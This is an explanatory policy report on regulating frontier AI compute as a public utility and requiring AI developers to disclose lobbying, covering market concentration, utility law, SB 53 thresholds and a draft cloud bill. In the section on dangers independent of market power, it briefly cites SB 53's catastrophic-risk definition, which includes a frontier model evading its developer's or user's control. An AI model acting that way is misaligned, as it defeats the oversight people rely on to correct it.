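# Treating frontier AI compute as public infrastructure and requiring AI developers to disclose their lobbying

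## What the two proposals ask for and why they are made together

Treating frontier AI compute as public infrastructure means placing the largest computing clusters used for AI under public duties or public control. Supporters often also want AI developers to disclose their lobbying: whom they pay, which officials they approach and what they want from them. Both proposals respond to the fact that a small number of companies own or rent most of the hardware that advanced AI needs. But the proposals would apply to partly different companies, and a legislature could pass either one alone.

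### Compute, the AI stack and the frontier

Compute means the chips, data centres and running time used to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, thousands of linked chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, gradually adjusting the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also takes compute, a little for each request but a great deal when millions of people use it. A developer that loses its chips cannot train its next model or serve customers with its current one.

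Investors and lawyers describe the AI industry as a stack of layers. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, counts four: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In its example, ChatGPT in 2023 was an application that used a model (GPT-4), the model ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Azure needed chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Whoever controls a lower layer can raise prices for everyone above it, or refuse to deal with them. Compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that house them, is at the bottom of the stack.

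Frontier compute is the small number of clusters large enough to train or serve the most capable models, and the size required is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a cluster's peak speed. By its count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 100,000 in September 2024, and at that pace it would reach roughly 1.4 million by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory entry updated that month, lists 1.475 million for the site of that name in Memphis, Tennessee. A statute that defined frontier compute by the 2024 record would now cover sites one-fifteenth the size of Colossus 2.

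Most AI chips are outside the largest data centers. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported Epoch's finding that just over 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That is an average of about 200,000 per site.

The owners of compute and the developers who use it are often different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, get almost all of their compute from such companies and other cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half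 of the world total at the end of 2025. That estimate is tentative, and the share may grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and each year their compute quadrupled while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years.

### Three meanings of "public infrastructure"

People who call for AI to become public infrastructure want at least three different things, and Colossus 2 helps show how they differ. SpaceXAI owns the chips there and uses them for its own models. It also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and to two smaller AI companies, Cursor and Reflection. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

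Under public utility regulation, SpaceXAI would keep the site but take on special duties. Governments use this body of law for firms, usually private, that supply an essential service where competition is weak. A nondiscrimination duty would require the company to serve similar customers, including its own model business, on similar terms. Structural separation would ban it from owning one layer of the industry while competing in another, so it would have to give up either the data centre or the models. A cost-of-service rate would set the rent to cover costs plus an allowed return on invested capital.

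A dispute over access to AI models, one layer above compute, illustrates the purpose of such duties. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude, which Windsurf's AI coding tool relied on, after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy the company. Vanderbilt Law School recounts the episode in its summary of a 2026 report by Ramzanali and Rajan, who want a rule against unjust or unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality. SpaceXAI could similarly cut off Anthropic's access to compute, subject to the terms of their contract.

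Public ownership adds a government supplier without changing the rules for private companies. A state agency builds or buys a cluster and decides who may use it, usually as a public option, meaning a public service offered alongside private ones, like public schools or the Postal Service's parcel business in the United States. SpaceXAI would still set its own terms, but Anthropic, or more plausibly a university laboratory, would have another possible supplier. The term "public AI" can refer to either public ownership or regulation, since Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) define it to include both publicly owned layers of the stack and utility-style regulation of private firms.

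If the public owned shares in AI companies, it would own their machines only indirectly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the best-known proposal for such ownership in June 2026. His bill would levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and place the shares in a fund under a seven-member commission. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that the commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. It also estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year, or $350 billion, would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A half share in SpaceXAI would give the public a large say over Colossus 2, but it would not give Anthropic the right to rent chips there on any particular terms.

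Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that the bill also provides for "structural separation", a term drafters should use carefully because it has two meanings. In the bill it means splitting a company's AI business from its other business so that the tax reaches only the AI part, while in utility law it means keeping the owner of one layer out of another.

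### Why electricity rules are a different matter

Much of the American legislation on data centres in 2026 concerns their power supply, not who gets to use the chips. In October, Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, described a Senate bill that would make data centres pay for the extra transmission needed to serve them as well as a share of the existing network. New sites of at least 20 megawatts would also pay the costs they add to generation, storage and distribution. In September, Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, reported a vote of 417 to 3 in favour of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which has a similar purpose.

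The compute proposal would treat the data centre as a utility whose customers are the people who rent chips. This is easy to confuse with electricity regulation, because the state commissions that oversee electricity companies now have a large say in where data centres go, as PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes. But in electricity law, the utility is the power company and the data centre is its customer. SpaceXAI could therefore pay every charge in the Senate bill and still refuse Anthropic as a customer.

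The two bodies of rules can conflict on fairness. A nondiscrimination duty protects customers from unequal treatment, but the Senate bill would explicitly let states treat data centres less favourably than other large industrial customers. One technology official complained to Harder of an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" for a single industry.

### Lobbying, indirect influence and capture

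Lobbying is contact with officials to influence law or policy, and each disclosure law has its own definition of which contacts count. In the United States, registered lobbyists file a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, with Congress. Indirect influence means attempts to shape policy by other means, such as election spending, trade groups and funded research. A cloud company's employee who meets a senator's staff about a compute bill is lobbying. If the same company gives money to a committee that campaigns against the senator, a lobbying law may not cover the payment, though election law may.

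An LD-2 report comes from the people doing the lobbying. A legislative footprint comes from the people being lobbied, and is a public record of who contributed to a law's text and whom its drafters met. Both let outsiders see lobbying without limiting it.

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. A rule that a company likes may still be a good one, so showing capture requires showing that the public lost by it. Lawmakers have often designed utility law to help the industries it governs. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) points out that they used it to speed the building of railways and power systems as well as to prevent abuses, and that some critics therefore call the whole field a product of capture.

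### The argument that joins the two proposals

One reason to pair the proposals is that concentrated ownership of compute gives companies both the motive and the money to lobby. When five companies own most of it, a single rule can be worth a great deal to each of them, while the thousands of businesses that rent chips each have a smaller stake and are harder to organise. Sitaraman and Narechania warned in 2023 that concentration in AI could give a few companies outsized influence over public information, on top of the political influence they have through lobbying. That November Sitaraman (2023), in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, told a Senate forum that economic power often becomes political power, and that the federal government might come to depend on a few firms for critical resources. The brief cites general research on wealthy people and interest groups in American politics, so the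 claim about AI companies was an inference at that point.

Regulating compute would give companies even more reason to lobby. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus sites, so a regulator that could change the price by 1% could move up to $150 million a year between Anthropic and the company it pays. Both would have reason to spend heavily to influence that decision. Sitaraman and Narechania also propose licences, partly to keep unsafe operators out, but an established company could lobby for conditions that only a company of its size can meet. Companies would have reason to lobby under public ownership too, since someone has to allocate time on the public machines. The Sanders fund would have the same problem, because its seven commissioners would hold half the stock of the companies lobbying them.

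Sanders has connected the two subjects. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that the companies' ability to spend against political opponents in elections makes it harder for him to talk with their executives.

Supporters offer disclosure as the safeguard. If a filing shows that a company pressed for a licence condition, and a legislative footprint shows that the drafters adopted its wording, a rival or a journalist can object before the rule takes effect. This protection is modest, because somebody must read the filings and have the standing to act on them, and because disclosure does not equalise the money on each side.

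Someone can still support one proposal without the other. The argument for a nondiscrimination duty rests on prices, access and the danger of depending on a few suppliers, so it would hold even if AI companies did no lobbying. Disclosure also appeals to people who think the market for compute is competitive enough. Someone who expects the industry to capture any compute regulator may prefer not to create one, but still want disclosure to show who is trying to influence other rules.

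The two proposals would also cover different companies. A duty on compute owners would apply to Oracle but mostly not to OpenAI, which rents its compute, while a lobbying disclosure duty on "AI developers" would cover OpenAI and might not cover Oracle. A drafter who wants both measures to cover the same companies would have to write the definitions to include them.

### How the idea spread

The legal scholarship came first. Tejas Narechania argued in a 2022 law review article that machine learning has the traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. His 2023 brief with Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, listed regulatory tools based on this argument. At the Senate forum, Sitaraman called cloud computing and AI models "essential utilities". Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) then set out the full argument in *An Antimonopoly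 Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

The discussion widened in 2025. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveyed what governments were already doing. In July, *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, discussed the utility idea and called for a public jobs programme for displaced workers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research centre that Sitaraman directs, published a paper on neutrality rules in January 2026 and another in March that proposed turning stranded data centres into a public cloud if the AI boom ends in a crash. By June 2026 a Reuters commentary was also discussing the utility idea.

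That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that he saw a future where "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which people buy it from OpenAI on a meter. Supporters of utility regulation have quoted him since, but he was describing a way to charge for a product, and did not commit OpenAI to any of the duties that utility law imposes.

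By late 2026 there were three fairly distinct camps. Antimonopoly lawyers such as Sitaraman and Narechania want to impose utility duties on private owners and create a public option alongside them. Public-AI advocates want systems that stay in public hands, and Aspen Digital lists the three features that matter as public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. The third camp wants the public to hold equity stakes. Sanders supports this, as does *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), and President Trump has suggested a version.

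Critics of state ownership on the right, including Kimball (2026) in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, object that a government with a stake in AI companies would have a strong incentive never to let them fail. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, rejects equity stakes as "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). Open-access advocates favor open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and worry that whoever controls large computing clusters will also control who may build AI. Transparency campaigners want the lobbying records whether or not compute becomes public infrastructure. The AI companies have no shared position, though OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

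## Deciding whether frontier compute qualifies as infrastructure, and which of it

A power company does not have a bakery's freedom to turn away customers for almost any reason and charge what it likes. Anyone drafting utility duties for compute has to explain why the owner of a data centre is more like the power company, and then decide which data centres the duties should cover.

### The features of a utility

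In October 2026 Sitaraman listed the features that utilities tend to share. They are usually inputs to many other activities. They are usually services, and because customers cannot trade a service as they could a good, the provider has a kind of power over them. Something also tends to limit competition, and he names four possibilities:

- natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one firm or a few can efficiently meet the entire demand
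- network effects, where the service becomes more valuable as more people use it
- functional monopoly, where a firm has some customers to itself, for example because switching would cost them too much
- interconnection, where firms in the same layer need links to each other, as postal services do across borders

A business does not need every feature of a utility to pass the test. Sitaraman compares the test to a family resemblance, and notes that lawmakers have applied utility principles to blacksmiths, wharves and grain elevators as well as railways and telephones. But most large businesses resemble a utility in some respect, so the test is easy to pass and therefore less persuasive.

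The older legal idea is that some businesses are "affected with a public interest". The US Supreme Court adopted this phrase from a seventeenth-century English judge in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), when it upheld a state law capping what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Grain from much of the Midwest passed through the city on its way east, and the nine firms that controlled the fourteen warehouses handling it agreed on their prices every year. The best-known early case in American utility law thus concerned an oligopoly, which helps people who want to regulate compute, since compute has no single owner either.

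For several decades judges also used the phrase to strike down price controls on businesses they thought had no public character, such as theatre ticket resale. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), when it upheld a minimum price for milk even though dairies were not utilities. An American legislature can therefore regulate the price of compute without first proving that compute is a utility. The features are still a good guide to whether it should do so and which duties would help.

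### Chips

Chips have the most concentrated supply, but the case for treating them as a utility is weak. Narechania and Sitaraman put Nvidia's share of the graphics chips used for AI at 80 to 95%, in figures from about 2023. TSMC makes the chips with machines that cost up to $200 million each and that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

Some of Nvidia's customers have bargaining power. Its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's (2026) methodology for its ownership estimates. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's total comes from those chips. The other hyperscalers, the giant data-centre companies, still depend mainly on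 Nvidia.

Chips are goods that buyers can use for years or resell, so buyers have much less to fear from the seller after the purchase than a tenant has from a landlord. Nvidia could still overcharge or favour certain buyers in a shortage, but antitrust law can deal with some of that. Narechania and Sitaraman want utility rules elsewhere in the stack, but for chips they begin with industrial policy, meaning government support for production.

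### Cloud computing

Cloud computing fits the test better. The customer rents time on someone else's machines, so the provider can raise the price or end the service whenever the contract allows. Many activities depend on cloud computing. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, argue that scientific research is now one of them, and that universities cannot afford to buy or rent chips on the scale research increasingly needs.

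Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%) together accounted for 61% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). US antitrust agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, and the smaller firms bring the total to about 1,360. That is below 1,800, the level above which the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated.

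The worldwide cloud market may be the wrong one to measure, though. It includes ordinary data storage and web hosting, and most of the firms in it could not supply 100,000 linked AI chips. The 71% of AI compute that five companies own is a more relevant figure, but it includes machines they keep for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the hyperscalers' use into renting to customers, running their own AI laboratories, and powering products such as advertising systems, but cannot show which is largest. Public data therefore do not show how concentrated the rental market for AI chips is. A legislature would be wise to require companies to report the missing data before imposing stricter rules.

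Switching costs are the best-documented limit on competition in the cloud. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* explains that customers can move data into a large cloud for free but may pay thousands of dollars in "egress fees" to move it out. At an illustrative rate of five cents per gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes would cost $5,000 and moving a petabyte would cost $50,000. Customers also have to adapt their software and retrain staff, and Narechania and Sitaraman mention businesses that would not switch even for a 20% discount. In 2024, however, Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced that they would waive egress fees for customers who leave entirely.

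Frontier developers have little reason to care about egress fees. Narechania and Sitaraman report that GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. At four bytes per token, that is 1.2 terabytes, which would cost $60 to move at the same rate. Moving a hundred times as much text would cost $6,000. Long contracts, software written for a particular chip and the shortage of spare clusters are more likely to tie a company like Anthropic to its suppliers. A ban on egress fees would help ordinary cloud customers but do almost nothing for frontier developers.

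Network effects are also stronger for ordinary cloud services than for training clusters. Programmers write tools for the cloud with the most users, and those tools attract more users. But another customer on a training cluster only makes it busier. Interconnection hardly applies, because a cloud company can serve its customers without any link to its rivals.

The most worrying evidence is of favouritism. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the US Federal Trade Commission found that hyperscalers put large companies they had invested in ahead of smaller startups for scarce chips. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk by a member of the same centre, compares cloud companies to the railways, which once carried 90% of America's coal and whose prices states and Congress regulated. The comparison works best when a cloud company also sells its own AI models, because a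 railway that owns a mine has a reason to delay other mines' coal.

### Training clusters

Large training clusters are harder to classify because their owners may not offer them to outside customers. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that Meta, one of the five largest owners, had no cloud division. A duty not to discriminate among customers would not affect a company that serves no outside customers. But this can change quickly. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how SpaceXAI built its clusters for its own models and then began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

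The natural monopoly argument is stronger for models than for the machines that train them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly because training is very expensive and each further use is cheap. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 per unit of service. One firm selling 4 billion units has an average cost of $1.50 per unit. If two firms each train such a model and each sell 2 billion units, their average cost is $2 per unit.

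Data centres do not have this cost structure. Twice as many chips cost roughly twice as much, so dividing chips between two owners wastes little. A training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, so a newcomer has to start large. But the world evidently has room for many clusters of that size, since Liang reported more than 60 very large sites in July 2026. Frontier compute is better described as an oligopoly with a very high cost of entry.

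### Spending, new entrants and prices

That cost keeps rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same full-year figures for two of the four, about $220 billion at Amazon and $170 billion at Microsoft. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP, about twice the average for 2009 to 2024.

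Supporters of regulation can fairly call this a barrier to entry. Google alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, some of which presumably secure parts and energy that its rivals also want. But these companies still seem to be competing rather than acting as an oligopoly, at least for now. Monopolists normally hold back supply to keep prices high, whereas these companies are adding capacity so fast that they are running short of cash. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

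Haranas reports that SpaceX, with 3% of the cloud market, and Anthropic, with 2%, reached the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, also has 2%. Amazon lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three. The combined share of the big three rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, so the latest figure of 61% suggests that the rise has stopped, though rounding could account for part of the change.

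Not all of these entrants add an independent source of compute. Anthropic's services run mostly on rented machines, so its 2% adds hardly any choice for customers looking for chips. SpaceX and CoreWeave do add some choice. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

Lack of money does not seem to be holding back the most successful developers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It might still limit a developer whose investors are less eager.

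The evidence on prices is weaker. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that compute has become cheaper over time, but add that cloud providers such as Amazon can earn margins of 30%. Their figures for Nvidia's chips also show that compute doesn't always get cheaper. The A100, released in 2020, cost $10,000. The H100, released in 2022, cost $40,000 and was about three times as fast, so the price per unit of speed rose by about a third.

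More recent gains have come from using chips better. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares this growth in the capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw compute, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. Customers may not have received all the benefit. In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply, and Klein says GPUs and memory are in tight supply.

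Some businesses can also avoid frontier compute altogether. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes several ways to make a capable model without a huge training run, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a model. Running costs are falling too, and Meta expects its Muse agent to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. These advances weaken the claim that frontier compute is essential to the whole economy. They are less help to someone trying to build the next leading model, because the leaders can apply the same methods on bigger clusters. Vipra and Korinek made a similar distinction in 2023, expecting intense competition among models behind the frontier.

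On market power alone, the case for treating compute as a utility is moderate for large AI clusters that companies rent out, and weak for chips and for clusters used only by their owners. The evidence of favouritism is more convincing than the evidence of high prices, and is strongest where a cloud company competes with its own customers.

### Dangers that do not depend on market power

Frontier compute might also deserve public control because of what people can make with it. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, shows what lawmakers have in mind. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

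- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A developer could cause harm on this scale without having a monopoly. Ten competing developers could be more dangerous than one because, as Vipra and Korinek warn, competition may push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But they also warn that if one model dominates, a flaw in it could affect the whole economy at once.

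This argument supports different rules, such as security standards or inspections for AI developers. Governments could impose these without treating developers as utilities, just as they license makers of explosives. Utility duties might interfere with these rules, since a nondiscrimination duty requires a company to serve customers whom a safety rule might require it to refuse. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes both neutrality rules for cloud companies and a requirement that they verify their customers' identities. A statute with both needs to specify which takes priority when they conflict.

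A third reason to regulate is dependence. Government agencies, including the US Department of Defense, and operators of critical infrastructure rely on commercial clouds. Utility law has traditionally aimed to keep service continuous and reliable, and a hospital whose cloud provider fails is in trouble no matter how many competitors that provider has. Dependence would therefore justify reliability standards even if the market for renting compute turned out to be competitive.

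A bill's findings should state which of these arguments the bill relies on, because the market-power argument applies to owners of compute such as Oracle, while the danger argument applies first to developers such as OpenAI.

### SB 53's definitions

A drafter would naturally start with SB 53 because other American laws have copied it. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further training to improve the model's behaviour or skills. A foundation model learns from a broad set of data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

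A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large developers.

All of these definitions concern training. A company that owns a million chips and rents them all out is not a frontier developer under SB 53, so a compute statute that borrowed the definition would not cover the compute providers it was meant to regulate.

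The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act originally also required a compute cost of at least $100 million and covered distilled models, but the state dropped both provisions in March 2026. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

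### Operations, megawatts, revenue and spending

SB 53 tells the department what to consider when it recommends new definitions, and three of the criteria are useful for comparing any thresholds. A company should be able to work out early whether the law will cover it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result.

Training operations do well on the first two. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips for 100 days. A developer can calculate this before training starts. Outsiders often cannot, since Our World in Data finds that about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure for training computation. Its *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer publishes nothing, researchers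 have to estimate the figure from information such as the hardware and how long it ran.

A fixed number of operations also becomes easier to reach over time. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's executive order introduced the figure in 2023. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could now reach it in about two days if a single run could use the whole site.

Megawatts are easier to check, because a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators. The statute would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the chips' rated power or to the whole site's draw. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a site with 60 megawatts of chips would draw about 120 megawatts and could fall on either side of a 100-megawatt threshold. The amount of computing per megawatt also rises over time. Between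 the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's electrical capacity rose roughly ninefold, from about 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power rose about seventeenfold.

Revenue is simple and auditors already check it, but it is a poor measure of compute. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with a small AI team has large revenue. SB 53 avoids covering companies like the supermarket chain by applying its revenue test only to those that have already crossed its threshold for computing operations.

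Spending follows compute more closely but is easier to manipulate. A developer that rents chips has an invoice, whereas Google's AI laboratory uses its parent company's machines at an internal price that Google sets. A fixed dollar threshold also corresponds to larger training runs as compute gets cheaper.

### How one company would fare

Merrow Labs is an invented company that owns a single data centre. In 2026 it has the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips and uses all of them for 40 days to train its main model. It doubles its chips every year. The power needed per chip-equivalent starts at 1.1 kilowatts and falls by a quarter each year, about the rate at which OpenAI's fleet improved. Renting the same capacity would cost $2.50 per chip-hour in 2026, and that price also falls by a quarter each year.

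The $500 million revenue threshold comes from SB 53 and the $100 million cost threshold from New York's original bill. The table applies each on its own. The 100-megawatt threshold is invented. The last row compares Merrow with the leading model. It starts from Our World in Data's figure of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and assumes growth of 4.3-fold a year, the long-run trend for notable models.

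| Measure and threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations, over 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶: no | 1.4 × 10²⁶: yes | 2.8 × 10²⁶: yes |
| Power, over 100 MW | 55 MW: no | 83 MW: no | 124 MW: yes |
| Previous year's revenue, over $500m | $150m: no | $300m: no | $600m: yes |
| Cost of training run, over $100m | $120m: yes | $180m: yes | $270m: yes |
| Share of the leading model's operations | 7% | 3% | 2% |

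Merrow becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 in 2027 and a large one in 2028, even though it falls further behind the leaders every year. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and by 2028 Merrow is arguably one of them. Many other developers would be in the same position. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

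The Center concludes that the legal definition should move with the frontier and be based on capabilities. A moving definition is clearly right for a law about market power, because a company with 2% of the leader's compute has little power over anyone. It is much less clear that it suits a law about danger, because if a model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it is no safer after a rival trains a bigger one. Better training methods are, if anything, a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

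Small choices about how to count compute can matter as much as the threshold. If Merrow followed its 40 days of training in 2026 with 20 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips, its total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 would cover it a year earlier. A company that wanted to avoid the law could stop just below the threshold or distil a smaller model from a larger one.

### A threshold for owners

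If Merrow sold its data centre and rented it back, every row about training would stay the same, but a duty on owners would now fall on the buyer. A compute statute therefore needs its own measure of the companies that control the hardware. It could use each company's share of all AI compute. The largest sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 27% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 44 million and a 5% threshold of 2.2 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 5% threshold would rise to about 7 million a year later without any amendment.

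Which companies a share threshold covers depends on the percentage the drafter chooses. Colossus 2 alone would be roughly 2 to 3% of the total, so a 5% rule could exclude SpaceXAI, even though its power over Anthropic is a good example of the problem. Global share may also be the wrong test of power over customers, who need a cluster that is available to rent and big enough for the job. A rule covering every company that rents out clusters above a certain size would include SpaceXAI and exclude Merrow, which has no customers.

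Either rule would need better data. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the compute Google DeepMind used in December 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is far too wide to determine whether a company has crossed a legal threshold. A reporting duty could apply to operators above a modest number of megawatts, which outsiders can check, and require them to state how many chips they have, how many they rent out and to whom. The heavier duties could then apply only to the operators that report renting out the most chips.

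The statute also needs to define "owner" carefully. Fitzgerald notes that Meta holds only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the sites once they open. A duty based on majority ownership would fall on the investors who hold the other 80%, even though Meta will use the machines. The statute could avoid this by defining the covered company as whoever decides how the chips are used, but it would also need to state who is responsible when a landlord and tenant share that decision.

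## Regulating private compute as a utility

After defining which owners of compute it covers, a statute must set their obligations. Legislatures have used several tools to regulate railways, telephone companies and banks, though Sitaraman points out that they never applied the same combination to every industry. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* discusses which tools might suit each layer of the AI stack. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) writes some of them into a draft federal bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act.

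The bill covers any company that rents out computing infrastructure, or the software platforms that run directly on it, and sets no minimum size. It excludes private clouds, which are machines a company keeps for its own use. Its definition of cloud computing comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and describes on-demand access to a shared pool of resources that customers can take up and release quickly. An ordinary cloud service fits that definition, but Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and SpaceXAI's lawyers could argue that a lease of an entire site is neither shared nor on demand. A drafter who wants the bill to cover frontier compute should name such leases explicitly.

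### Nondiscrimination duties

Under the bill, a cloud company would have to publish its prices, its policy on refusing customers and its rules for rationing scarce chips. It could not discriminate in access, price or quality among "similarly situated" users, including its own subsidiaries and any AI developer in which it has invested. The bill would also ban practices such as discounts for committing to spend a certain amount, free credits for new customers, fees for moving data out, and the use of customers' private information to design competing products.

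The model for regulating compute as a utility is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required American railways to charge reasonable prices, publish them and stop favouring some shippers over others. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) reports that large shippers such as Standard Oil had secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid the full price. Railways kept giving rebates after 1887, and Congress had to strengthen the law in 1903 and 1906. The Communications Act of 1934 put similar duties on telephone companies.

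One difficulty is deciding which customers are similar. A start-up that wants 100 chips for a week does not obviously deserve the same price as Anthropic, which commits billions of dollars a year. Long commitments save the owner money, because they reduce the risk of idle chips and help it borrow for construction. The bill would ban all volume discounts, which would stop owners from passing on those savings. A more careful rule would allow a discount if any customer can get it on the same terms and the owner can show that it reflects lower costs.

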